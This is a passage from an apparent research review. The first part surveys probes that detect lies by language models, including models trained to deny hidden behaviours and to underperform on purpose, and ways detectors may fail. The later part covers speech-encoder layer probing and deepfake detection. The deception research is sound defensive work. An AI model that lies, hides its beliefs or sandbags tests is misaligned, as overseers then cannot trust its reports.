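Every probe from earlier work failed at least one of the three shortcut tests. The probe with by far the most training data did worst on compliance, so a large training set alone does not prevent a probe from relying on shortcuts.

The last row shows the results of the researchers' own solution. They took simple statements, both plain and negated, and added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to always answer incorrectly. They then labelled both possible answers by whether they were true. In these examples, the false answer follows the instruction and is also more likely, so a probe can't use instruction-following or likelihood as a cue for truth. The perfect scores on the shortcut tests are unsurprising because the training data was designed to break those links. The result on the characters'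 answers is better evidence because nothing in the training data resembled them. On two Gemma models, the probe's AUROC on those answers never fell below 0.900.

This is a good reply to the objection, but it works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three shortcut tests, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character description. Some other cue must have affected its scores, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what it is. They also didn't test the FIBS probes, which came out a month later and had far more varied training data.

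### Whether deception is one thing

Even with clean training data, a single probe would struggle if white lies, bluffs and concealed goals left different traces in a model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method of placing a true statement after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They generated 57 more pairs of instructions. Twenty-three came from a taxonomy of deception, of which 16 covered types such as bluffs, hoaxes and partial truths, and seven were controls covering behaviour that isn't deceptive. The other 34 varied the phrasing of a general instruction to be honest or dishonest.

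They then trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, layer, set of facts and choice of tokens. They scored these on a small validation set of honest and deceptive answers from three sources, and used an analysis of variance to find out which choices mattered most. In its simplest form, the share of the variance due to one factor is

Σ *n_j* (*m_j* − *m*)² / Σ (*a_i* − *m*)²,

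where *a_i* is the AUROC of probe *i*, *m* is the mean over all probes, and *m_j* is the mean over the *n_j* probes that share option *j*, such as one particular instruction pair. If all the instruction pairs led to the same average AUROC, their share would be zero.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
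| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues found a small share for the layer, but they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, all in the middle or upper part of the network. Boxo and colleagues found accuracy close to chance in early layers, so a comparison across the whole network would probably have given the layer a larger share. The result means only that the exact choice among reasonable layers matters much less than the wording of the instructions.

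Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, because changing the type of deception in the instructions mattered far more than changing the facts. This result could also mean that the probes partly detect the instruction itself, which is the only thing that differs between the two halves of the training data. The second explanation better fits the original probe's failure when true and false answers followed the same character description.

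They then tested probes from layer 20 of Gemma on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers by the model. The original instruction pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. By contrast, probes trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

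The benefit of matching varied. In a game where the model had explicit instructions to lie, the original probe already had an AUROC of 0.984, and the best alternative added only 0.001. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know, the original probe scored 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. For deliberate underperformance on tests, the score rose from 0.518 to 0.657. Scores of 0.697 and 0.657 are still poor for probes picked with hindsight.

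Some of the gain may have come from removing a shortcut rather than from matching a type of deception. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe responds to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues found much the same failure in their compliance test.

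The practical value of matching depends on whether developers can pick a good probe in advance. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore more than noise, but this method requires labelled examples of the deception the developer wants to catch. They also created a new dataset for each type of deception by instructing the model to engage in it. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked among the top three for its own type in only eight. Several of the datasets were easy for many probes.

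The probes' scores also suggest that there are fewer than 16 kinds of deceptive signal. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had scores with an average correlation of 0.85. Six others, including those for concealment and overt lies, formed a looser group with a correlation of 0.53. Three more formed a third group, and the counterfeit probe did not fit into any group. A developer might therefore cover much of the range with a handful of probes, which would still need little compute.

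It is less clear whether broad training data could do the same job with a single probe. Cooney and colleagues trained one on the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on 31 models. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original instructions. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.) The effect varied widely even between closely related models. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B. The success of the FIBS probes suggests that broad data could work, but those probes were also more powerful and usually had the help of a follow-up question. Such a question makes different forms of deception more alike, because the probe only has to judge whether a short answer about the model's own conduct is false.

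More fundamentally, a probe for false statements has nothing to detect when a model deceives without making one. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. If the model later denied having misled the user, the probe might detect that false denial, but the operator would first have to ask a follow-up question.

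### Lies that models learn in training

Most evidence for probes comes from models that researchers instructed or pressured to lie. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) created the benchmark *Liars' Bench* to also cover lies learned in training. They asked a model the same question repeatedly without pressure and, if its answers agreed, counted a later reply that contradicted them as a lie. Some of the models had been trained to assume that the user has a particular gender and deny doing so, or to do badly on a test whenever the question contained certain phrases. In many of these settings, probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a balanced accuracy close to chance. So did an older method that asks the model unrelated questions and looks for patterns in its answers.

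These failures are partly in doubt because the labels may be wrong. In one part of the benchmark, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge correctly when the wording is harmless but incorrectly when the request sounds harmful. When Cooney and colleagues had another language model recheck Llama 3.3 70B's transcripts from this part, it disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest replies. Their own spot checks suggested that the key was wrong for about a third of the underlying questions.

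A model trained to deny that it knows the user's gender may have learned only to produce the denial, without representing it as false. A probe that finds no deception would then be correct. Smith and Chughtai (2025) pointed out that labelling strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models with hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs in question. Llama 3.3 70B, on which many of these models are based, also seems to describe its own behaviour unreliably. Without any special training, it falsely reported having four hidden behaviours in 17.5–20% of answers, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

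Cooney and colleagues therefore trained their own models. They wrote instructions that described a hidden behaviour, recorded a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to about 2,000 questions under those instructions, and lightly edited the responses. They then trained the same model to give these responses without the instructions. Training two versions of Qwen on seven behaviours produced 13 usable models. Each model reasons openly about its behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer. Cooney and colleagues discarded any lie where the reasoning didn't clearly reveal what the model believed.

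They also tested whether the beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use feminine endings when it translates the user's first-person sentence into French. The older Qwen models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such cases, and the newer ones did in 78%. The models that do badly at maths on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. This is better evidence of belief than most earlier studies had, but it isn't proof.

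The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on these models than on models with instructions to lie:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

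Part of the fall in balanced accuracy is due to the threshold, which the researchers set in advance to flag 1% of ordinary replies. If the first probe also flagged 1% of honest answers in this test, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only 5% of the lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but an operator doesn't have labelled lies to choose a better threshold with.

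Cooney and colleagues tried to remedy this with the "Did you lie?" probe. They told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie, and asked it which country a famous city was in. They then asked whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no". When they gave an untrained model the instructions about the user's gender and left them in place, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe. The follow-up question helped the probe recognise an unfamiliar kind of lie. The probe did worse on the trained models, which suggests that training changed the activations in ways that made the lie harder to detect.

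A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That comparison is unfair to the probes, because both this test and the later one with the FIBS probes included only lies that the chain of thought revealed.

Cooney and colleagues describe two possible uses for lie detectors. A detector could provide one useful clue among many in an audit, which requires only a moderate signal, or it could support claims such as "this model almost certainly has no hidden goal". They consider the second, more ambitious use well out of reach with current methods. They also note that none of their models had been trained to evade a detector, so their tests may still be too easy.

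Hollinsworth and colleagues later reported a median AUROC of 0.94 on the same behaviours, compared with the earlier 0.75, which weakens this case but doesn't remove it. To find out why their axial probe did better, they also tested simple linear probes trained on FIBS, which had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer. At the best layer, the more powerful design therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 difference. The other 0.11 or so could come from the larger training set, the different questions and honest answers, or the choice of models, since Cooney and colleagues averaged over two versions of Qwen and Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't separate these causes.

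The improvement was also uneven. The mean AUROC rose from about 0.74 to 0.91 on the four behaviours unrelated to gender or maths, and from about 0.83 to 0.95 on the two gender models. On the maths model it fell slightly, from about 0.74 to 0.70. The axial probe's scores here come from transcripts that included the chain of thought, where the model states its secret. When a follow-up question replaced the reasoning, the median for the same seven behaviours was 0.90, but the mean for the gender models was only 0.82. That test also used different honest answers, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, the evidence of a large advance is strongest for the first four behaviours.

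### Probes in an open competition

A competition in July 2026 gave the designers of lie detectors less control over the tests. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies by 13 versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, published the results of the organisers' baseline detectors. A small language model that read only the transcripts had a mean AUROC of 0.758. The three baseline probes scored between 0.565 and 0.644, and their balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.56.

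Results varied widely around the averages. On the easier of the two datasets, a probe that used a follow-up question had an AUROC of 0.989 on Qwen, 0.753 on Gemma and 0.479 on Nemotron. An operator who had tested it only on Qwen would have had good reason to trust it. EleutherAI researchers tested five linear probes on a broader collection of data, and each probe gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies on at least one dataset.

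The paper's best method without access to the models' internals reached 0.926. The small language model answered the question itself, broke the suspect reply into separate factual claims, and judged whether any were false. Adding the suspect model's assessment of its own reply, and a linear probe for cases with no checkable claims, raised the score to 0.945.

Text-based detectors had an advantage in the competition because many of the lies contradicted facts that a small model could have learned. EleutherAI's researchers expect this approach to become less effective as models lie about matters their monitors can't check. They would keep using probes, but replace the single general probe with several narrow ones. These might detect that a reply is very short, that it contains a factual error, or that the model reversed a decision partway through a task. The results would determine which detector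 to run on the reply next.

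## Where speech encoders hold acoustic, phonetic, word and speaker information

Speech researchers usually know which sound, word or speaker a recording contains, so they can test directly whether each kind of information has a fixed place in a network. Studies repeatedly find a rough order, in which the early layers resemble the raw sound, information about phones peaks in later layers, and word meaning peaks later still. But the depth of each peak varies with the amount of training audio and with what the encoder learned to predict, and speaker information doesn't fit this order well.

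### From sound to words and back

Many later studies build on the layer-by-layer analysis of wav2vec 2.0 that Pasad and colleagues published in 2021. They ran recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, through the 12-layer and 24-layer models and examined each layer using canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and mutual information.

The earliest layers learn features similar to the mel spectrogram, which engineers used to design by hand. In the 24-layer models, CCA similarity to the mel spectrogram stays above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional block to the second transformer layer.

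In the 12-layer model, phonetic information peaks at layers 6 and 7. The 24-layer model trained on the larger of two audio collections has two peaks, one at layer 11 and one at layers 18 and 19. Between them, phonetic information dips while word identity is strongest, from layer 12 to layer 18. Pasad and colleagues suggest that these middle layers draw most heavily on context and keep less of the low-level detail. A 24-layer model with the same design and training task, but trained on only 960 hours of audio, shows no such dip, so the second peak comes from the amount of training audio, not the size of the network.

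To find which layers hold word meaning, the researchers compared the activations for each word with GloVe vectors, which represent a word by the words that appear near it in written text. The similarity was highest at layers 7 and 8 of the smaller model and layers 14 to 16 of the larger one. They also compared the activations with people's judgements of which words are similar in meaning, and the match was closest at layer 15 of the larger model.

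Layers become less similar to the output of the convolutional blocks until about the middle of the network, then more similar again. Pasad and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

The training task explains why the last layers return to acoustic information. For each hidden stretch of audio, wav2vec 2.0 chooses from candidates that are simplified versions of the convolutional blocks' output, so its final output has to resemble the right candidate. The middle layers can use the surrounding words to work out what is missing, but the last layers have to turn that guess back into a description of the sound.

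Fine-tuning the model to transcribe speech removes the return toward the input, because the last layers now have to produce letters. Layers 19 to 24 of the larger model also carry more information about word identity than before. The top layers change the most, which led the researchers to suspect that the pretrained versions were a poor starting point for transcription, so they reset some of them to random values before fine-tuning the smaller model. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting three layers cut the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, resetting only the last layer cut it from 11.3% to 10.9%.

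At least one of the last two layers also usually breaks the trend of the layers before it. This break disappears when part of the input is masked, as it was in pretraining, and only the masked parts are measured. A probe that reads these layers on complete recordings uses them under conditions they were not trained for.

### Why the peaks move

In their 2022 comparison of 11 encoders, Pasad and colleagues found that the last layers become more like the input again mainly in models that, like wav2vec 2.0, are trained to recover local features of the sound. In HuBERT and WavLM, which predict clusters taken from a middle layer of an earlier network, phone and word information is in later layers and drops less at the end. In an untrained network, the activations barely change from layer to layer, so the pattern comes from training.

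Pasad and colleagues linked the position of the peaks to the training objective. But wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in both the loss function and the labels they predict, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of these differences. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated them by training new models. They trained the 12-layer HuBERT and a version of it that used wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss. Both versions had HuBERT's usual two rounds of training, first on acoustic clusters and then on clusters from the first-round HuBERT.

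The choice of labels mattered much more than the choice of loss, which made little difference. With either loss, phonetic information fell sharply after layer 9 in the first-round models, much as it does in wav2vec 2.0, but not in the second-round models. The CCA score for words peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7 after the first round, and at about 0.66 in layer 9 after the second. Longer training doesn't explain this, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds together still behaved like a first-round model. A third round of HuBERT training raised the word score again.

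What the last layers encode therefore depends on how closely the labels resemble sound. They have to encode acoustic information again if the labels are clusters of acoustic features, but can keep phonetic information if the labels come from a layer that already separates phones. However, Huo and Dunbar tested only small models and measured only correlations with phones, words and speakers.

Tests of grammar show the same contrast between self-supervised encoders and encoders trained to transcribe speech. In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) synthesised 116,300 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ in one word or word ending, and only one is acceptable. They trained linear probes on 16 speech models to tell the two apart. In self-supervised encoders such as HuBERT,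 accuracy peaked in the middle of the network and fell sharply in the final layers, while in encoders trained to transcribe speech it held steady or improved.

Different kinds of linguistic information also peaked at different depths, so no single layer is best for all of them. Probes could detect syntax errors from the lower-middle layers on, but often detected errors in word endings only in the last few layers. The best self-supervised models scored above 90% on syntax but only about 60% on sentences such as "A hammer is used for boiling", where the error lies in the meaning.

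### Speaker identity, age and gender

Studies disagree about which layers hold speaker identity, even when they examine the same model. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, probed 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. Their speaker probes did best at around layers 2 to 4 and worse at layers 5 to 9, where phone probes do well.

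Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, trained small MLPs on 11 encoders with recordings of 1,327 speakers. The best layer for speaker identity was between 0 and 4 in five of the six small encoders, where layer 0 is the output of the convolutional blocks, and between 3 and 7 in the five larger ones. The exception was the small English wav2vec 2.0 model, which peaked at layer 9. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found that the same model peaks at layer 12:

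| Layer | Speaker identified correctly | Phone identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 75.6% |
| 9 | 67.3% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| 11 | 67.6% | 56.4% |
| 12 | 95.3% | 58.7% |

Pooling may account for part of the disagreement. Gubian and colleagues averaged activations over one speech sound, Chiu and colleagues averaged over a whole recording, and Shen and colleagues used single 20-millisecond frames. Chiu and colleagues also reported their peaks on a test set of only 200 recordings, so one recording changes the accuracy by half a percentage point. But the speaker probe's accuracy also peaks twice, as the table shows, and Gubian and colleagues saw it rise again in the final layer of some models. When two peaks are similar in height, small changes in method can decide which layer counts as the best.

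The late rise fits the experiment by Huo and Dunbar. In their first-round models, speaker scores were highest in the final layers, where phone and word scores fell. In the second-round models, speaker scores dropped in those layers instead. The labels that keep phone and word information in the last layers thus also seem to reduce speaker information there.

Some large encoders represent speaker identity in their late layers, contrary to the common view that late layers discard it. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) compared the 24-layer WavLM with two much smaller networks trained to represent speakers. A classifier that identified speakers from a weighted sum of WavLM's layers relied mainly on layers up to 12. Such weights don't reliably show where information is, so the researchers also used centred kernel alignment,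 which measures whether recordings that are similar in one layer are also similar in another. By this measure, the final layers of the speaker networks resembled both the early layers of WavLM and layers 21 to 23. Chiu and colleagues also found that speaker identity returned in the final layers of some large encoders.

Networks trained to tell speakers apart reverse the usual order of information across layers. A phoneme classifier relied mostly on their first block, and its error rate was about 34%, compared with 4.3% for WavLM. Training on speaker differences does little to develop detailed phonetic information in the deeper layers.

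Other properties of a voice are spread more evenly across layers or are concentrated in different ones. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, pitch was easiest to extract at layer 0 or 1 in all 11 encoders, while tempo was easiest to extract at layers 9 to 11 in the small encoders and at layer 15 or later in the large ones. Gender was easy to extract at every layer. Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov (2026), in *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech*, found a similar pattern in a version of Whisper adapted to Kazakh. Information about age and gender was strong at every layer, information about speaker identity varied only weakly between layers, and emotion was clearest in the middle layers.

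*Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, using linear probes on 24 encoders and seven collections of English speech. It compares ordinary transformers with Conformers, which add a convolution to every transformer layer. Because the encoders have different numbers of layers, the paper reports where each probe performed best as a fraction of the network's depth. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues conclude that Conformers identify phonemes and gender in early layers, whereas transformers identify phonemes, accent and the duration of sounds in deeper layers.

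Their own figures suggest a different explanation for gender and accent. Twelve of the 17 transformers are versions of Whisper. Splitting these from the other five gives the following average positions:

| Property | 7 Conformers | 12 Whisper encoders | 5 other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 16% | 34% | 15% |
| Accent | 35% | 67% | 34% |
| Phoneme | 21% | 57% | 31% |
| Duration of a sound | 70% | 55% | 48% |

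For gender and accent, the other transformers match the Conformers almost exactly, so the apparent effect of architecture is a difference between Whisper and the other models. Roll and colleagues found no such difference between multilingual and English-only versions of Whisper, so training on many languages is probably not the cause. The cause could be Whisper's training task or the amount of its training data.

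The phoneme results are too weak to support either reading. With 39 categories, the best probe on each encoder was right only 6–17% of the time, compared with the 76% Shen and colleagues reached on the small wav2vec 2.0 model. The phoneme peak also ranged from 25% to 80% of the depth across three versions of Whisper with the same size and design. In one version of HuBERT, the peak was at the very start of the network, which conflicts with every other study discussed here.

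### How much of a layer the information takes up

A probe's accuracy shows that information is available in an activation, but not how much of the activation that information accounts for. Accuracies for different properties can't be compared directly, because naming one of many speakers and naming one of 39 phones are not equally hard. Labels can also be correlated, so a probe may appear to find grammatical categories when it only recognises words that nearly always belong to one category.

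Shen and colleagues addressed these problems with an *encoding probe*, which works in the opposite direction. Instead of predicting a label from the activation *h*, it predicts the activation from a list of known features. These were 25 acoustic measurements, the probability of each phone, the speaker's identity, a vector for the current word, and its grammatical properties. The error is the share of variance that the prediction *ĥ* leaves unexplained,

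*U* = Σ ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the mean activation. The researchers then removed one group of features, trained the probe again and measured how much *U* rose. If the remaining features already supply the same information, *U* stays the same. This allowed them to show that grammar is more than a by-product of word identity in these models, since removing either group raised the error even when the other was still there.

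In the small wav2vec 2.0 model, removing the speaker's identity raised the error less than removing the acoustic measurements or the phones, yet an ordinary probe on the last layer identified the speaker correctly 95% of the time and the phone only 59% of the time. A property can be very easy to extract even if it accounts for only a small part of the variation in a layer.

Speaker identity contributed less in a version of the model fine-tuned for transcription. In a version that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned to identify speakers, it dominated the upper layers. From about layer 7, removing the phones or the acoustic measurements barely changed how much was explained, while removing speaker identity left almost nothing explained. Ordinary probes could still identify phones in those layers better than chance.

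Another model, fine-tuned to identify speakers on a different collection of recordings, looked much like the original wav2vec 2.0. Shen and colleagues suggest this was because the audiobooks in their test were too unlike that model's training data, or because its fine-tuning worked differently. Either way, knowing that a network was trained to recognise speakers isn't enough to predict what its upper layers contain.

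One weakness of the encoding probe is that a group of features can explain more just because it contains more numbers. Compressing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size. Comparing the same features across models is therefore safer than comparing different features within one model. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe also can't show that the network uses a property.

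### The cost of choosing the wrong layer

Many systems use only the final layer of a frozen encoder. *Listening at the Right Layer*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that across encoders with several kinds of training, the final layer scored at least 10 points below the best layer in about half of the combinations of encoder and task. The largest gaps were 24 to 38 points.

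A closely related paper, *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder*, reports the same range of losses on environmental sounds, city noises, music genres and emotion in speech. The largest figures therefore don't come from recognising phones or speakers. Still, the 2022 comparison by Pasad and colleagues found a similar pattern in speech recognition and language understanding, where the best single layer was never one of the top two layers. For speech recognition with three of the encoders, that layer also beat a learned combination of all layers by 4–9%.

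*Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder* also proposes a way to choose a layer without task labels, which is to pick the one whose activations spread most evenly over the available directions. This lowered the character error rate in 11 of 12 tests of speech recognition with little training data, by 17.0% on average. The rule does not hold for encoders that predict fixed clusters, as HuBERT does, or for those whose training takes speakers into account. Adding a probe trained on a few labelled examples recovered 83–89% of the avoidable loss. For a new kind of label, a small test on each layer is therefore safer than relying on published results about which layer works best.

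### Tests on new voices, languages and recording conditions

Most of these studies train and test their probes on the same collection of recordings. Roll and colleagues used seven collections but averaged the peak positions and did not test whether a probe trained on one collection works on another. Cross-domain tests of phone probes are rare, and the clearest one is from 2020.

*Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties* (Ma, Ryant and Liberman, 2020) used TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences that exists in several versions. These include the original, recordings from a second microphone, and copies sent over telephone lines, a mobile network, or a cellular phone in a moving van. The words and speakers stay the same, so any drop in performance between versions comes from the recording conditions. The researchers trained classifiers on the last layer of four early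 pretrained encoders and tested every pairing of six versions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that are correct.

On average, the probes still worked fairly well when the version changed between training and testing. F1 for phones fell by only 12–14% of its original value with the two most robust encoders, by 26.8% with the least robust, and by half with hand-designed acoustic features. Some pairings did much worse, so an operator who knew only the average would badly overestimate how well a probe works on a poor phone line. A logistic-regression probe on DeCoAR, the best encoder overall, scored above 70% when trained and tested on clean speech, but below 30% when trained on clean speech and tested on the van recordings. In the worst pairing, the probe confused nearly every phone with silence or with the vowel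 in "cut".

These encoders are older than wav2vec 2.0, and the study used only their last layers, so it can't show whether a middle layer of a newer encoder would transfer better. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and measured phonetic information in the small HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 models. The information fell at every layer as the noise increased, but layers 9 to 11 consistently kept the most. The probe was tested on noises it hadn't been trained on, but its training data was still noisy speech, so a probe trained only on clean speech could do much worse.

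In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) tested, without a probe, how stable activations are when the audio is altered. They made two altered copies of each of 2,620 recordings by randomly adding noise, shifting the pitch by up to four semitones, changing the volume or blanking out short stretches. They checked whether the activation at each moment in one copy was closer to the activation at the same moment in the other copy than to those at other moments. In HuBERT and WavLM, the match became good within the first fifth of the layers and stayed good. In the small wav2vec 2.0 model and the data2vec encoder, it broke down about 90% of the way through the layers.

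In wav2vec 2.0, stability is low around layer 11, where other studies also found problems. Shen and colleagues' phone probe dropped from 73.9% at layer 10 to 56.4% at layer 11. In the French model tested by Gubian and colleagues, speaker probes on layers 11 and 12 did worse than probes on an untrained network. These layers are a poor choice for a probe even when recording conditions stay the same. High stability isn't always good, though, because a layer can stay stable under pitch shifts by discarding pitch, which would harm a probe that needs to recognise voices.

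The encoders themselves are fairly robust across languages. Gubian and colleagues tested each of their four models on five languages, including Thai, which none had been pretrained on. Phone and tone probes followed a similar curve in every case. These probes did somewhat better on models pretrained on the test language, but the advantage was usually small and appeared only from layers 4 to 6 onwards. Speaker probes showed no such advantage. However, Gubian and colleagues trained a new probe for each language, so their results don't show that a phone probe trained on English works on Vietnamese.

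Evidence on transfer to new languages is less encouraging. In *Multilingual Phonological Feature Recognition with Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026), a phoneme recogniser had an error rate of 40.38% on French, Italian and Russian, although its training data had included some French and Russian. A system that predicted features of each sound, such as voicing or tongue position, transferred better. Its average F1 for these features was 73.56%, compared with 66.90% for features derived from the recogniser's phonemes. Both systems are complete recognisers, so they are only a rough guide to how a small probe would perform. But the results suggest that labels for properties shared by many sounds transfer better than labels for the sounds themselves.

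New speakers seem to be less of a problem for phone probes. Gubian and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy was very similar whether or not the test speakers were in the training data. They also found that phones and speakers vary along nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, which may explain this result, since a change of voice should then barely move the score of a linear phone probe.

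None of these studies includes a comparable test for speaker probes. Each one trains and tests its probes on the same speakers in the same collection, and audiobook readers often use the same room and microphone throughout. A probe that identifies the speaker correctly 95% of the time may partly be detecting the equipment. The versions of TIMIT would allow a direct test because they all contain the same speakers. Researchers could train a probe to identify the speakers from the clean recordings, then test it on the telephone recordings.

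## Which layers reveal synthetic speech

Synthetic speech can differ from real speech in fine acoustic detail, voice quality and rhythm. These are easiest to extract at different depths of an encoder, so it isn't obvious which layer a deepfake detector should read. One published study favours the lower layers, another the middle ones, and a third also gives high weight to layers near the end. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how the studies measure a layer's importance.

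### Traces of synthesis

Many speech generators use one network to produce a compact description of the sound, such as a mel spectrogram, and a second network, the vocoder or decoder, to turn that description into a waveform. The waveform has many more time steps than the description, so the second network often contains upsampling layers, which lengthen the sequence. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) showed that these layers leave traces in the sound. Some designs add steady tones, and others weaken a band of frequencies. The traces appear even when the network's weights are random, so they come from its design rather than its training.

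*Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) predicts where such tones should appear when a decoder builds the waveform from short overlapping frames. If each frame starts *H* samples after the last, anything that all frames have in common repeats every *H* samples. At *F* samples per second, this produces tones at multiples of *F*/*H*, which is 6,000 Hz here. In 200 recordings from the speech generator CosyVoice2, the average spectrum had a narrow peak near 6 kHz, as predicted, and another near 10 kHz. The encoders in this report could pick up only the first peak, because they take audio at 16,000 samples per second, which contains no frequencies above 8 kHz.

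In natural speech, vocal fold vibrations vary slightly in length (jitter) and strength (shimmer), and a vocoder can also leave traces by making them too smooth or too irregular. A generator may get the prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) wrong too, and these errors take more context to notice than a steady tone. Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore expect vocoder traces to show in early and middle layers and irregular prosody in late ones.

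Tests on individual types of fake also suggest that depth matters, but the best layers differ by type. In *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer of the 12-layer WavLM, using ASVspoof 5, a public collection with fakes from 32 methods. For unit selection, a method that joins pieces of recorded speech, the equal error rate (EER) reached about 80% in early layers, which means the probes tended to rate these fakes as more genuine than real speech. The EER fell to about 5% after layer 6. By contrast, three text-to-speech methods had EERs above 30% in late layers and lower ones in the middle. Fakes altered by filters designed to fool detectors had EERs above 20% at every layer.

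Mallat and colleagues suggest that late layers do well because they are sensitive to voice quality. The layers' correlation with the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which measures how clear or breathy a voice is, rose from 0.55 at the input to the first layer to 0.94 at layer 12. Correlation with most measures of pitch and spectrum peaked around layer 7.

A second study of the same encoder casts doubt on this explanation. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained linear probes to predict the harmonics-to-noise ratio directly. The probes explained 91% of its variance at layer 1 but only 72% at layer 12. The results probably conflict because the correlation analysis considers only one direction in each layer, the one that best matches a set of 17 acoustic measures. A probe can easily extract a property that does not lie along that direction. Voice quality may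 therefore become more prominent in late layers without becoming easier for a probe to extract.

### Low layers or middle layers

The best-known evidence for low layers comes from El Kheir and colleagues, who trained their classifiers on a weighted sum of all layers of each frozen encoder. On average, the learned weights were highest in layers 1 to 4 of the small 12-layer encoders and around layers 4 to 7 of the large 24-layer ones. The pattern was similar for both classifiers and for most types of fake speech. The main exception was partly faked speech, where the weights in large encoders shifted towards layers 12 to 21. El Kheir and colleagues suggest that the classifier was detecting breaks in fluency where real and fake segments meet.

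They then kept only the first few layers of each encoder and retrained the classifiers. The table shows the EER averaged over the ten test sets, the three encoders of each size and both classifiers.

| Layers kept | Small encoders | Large encoders |
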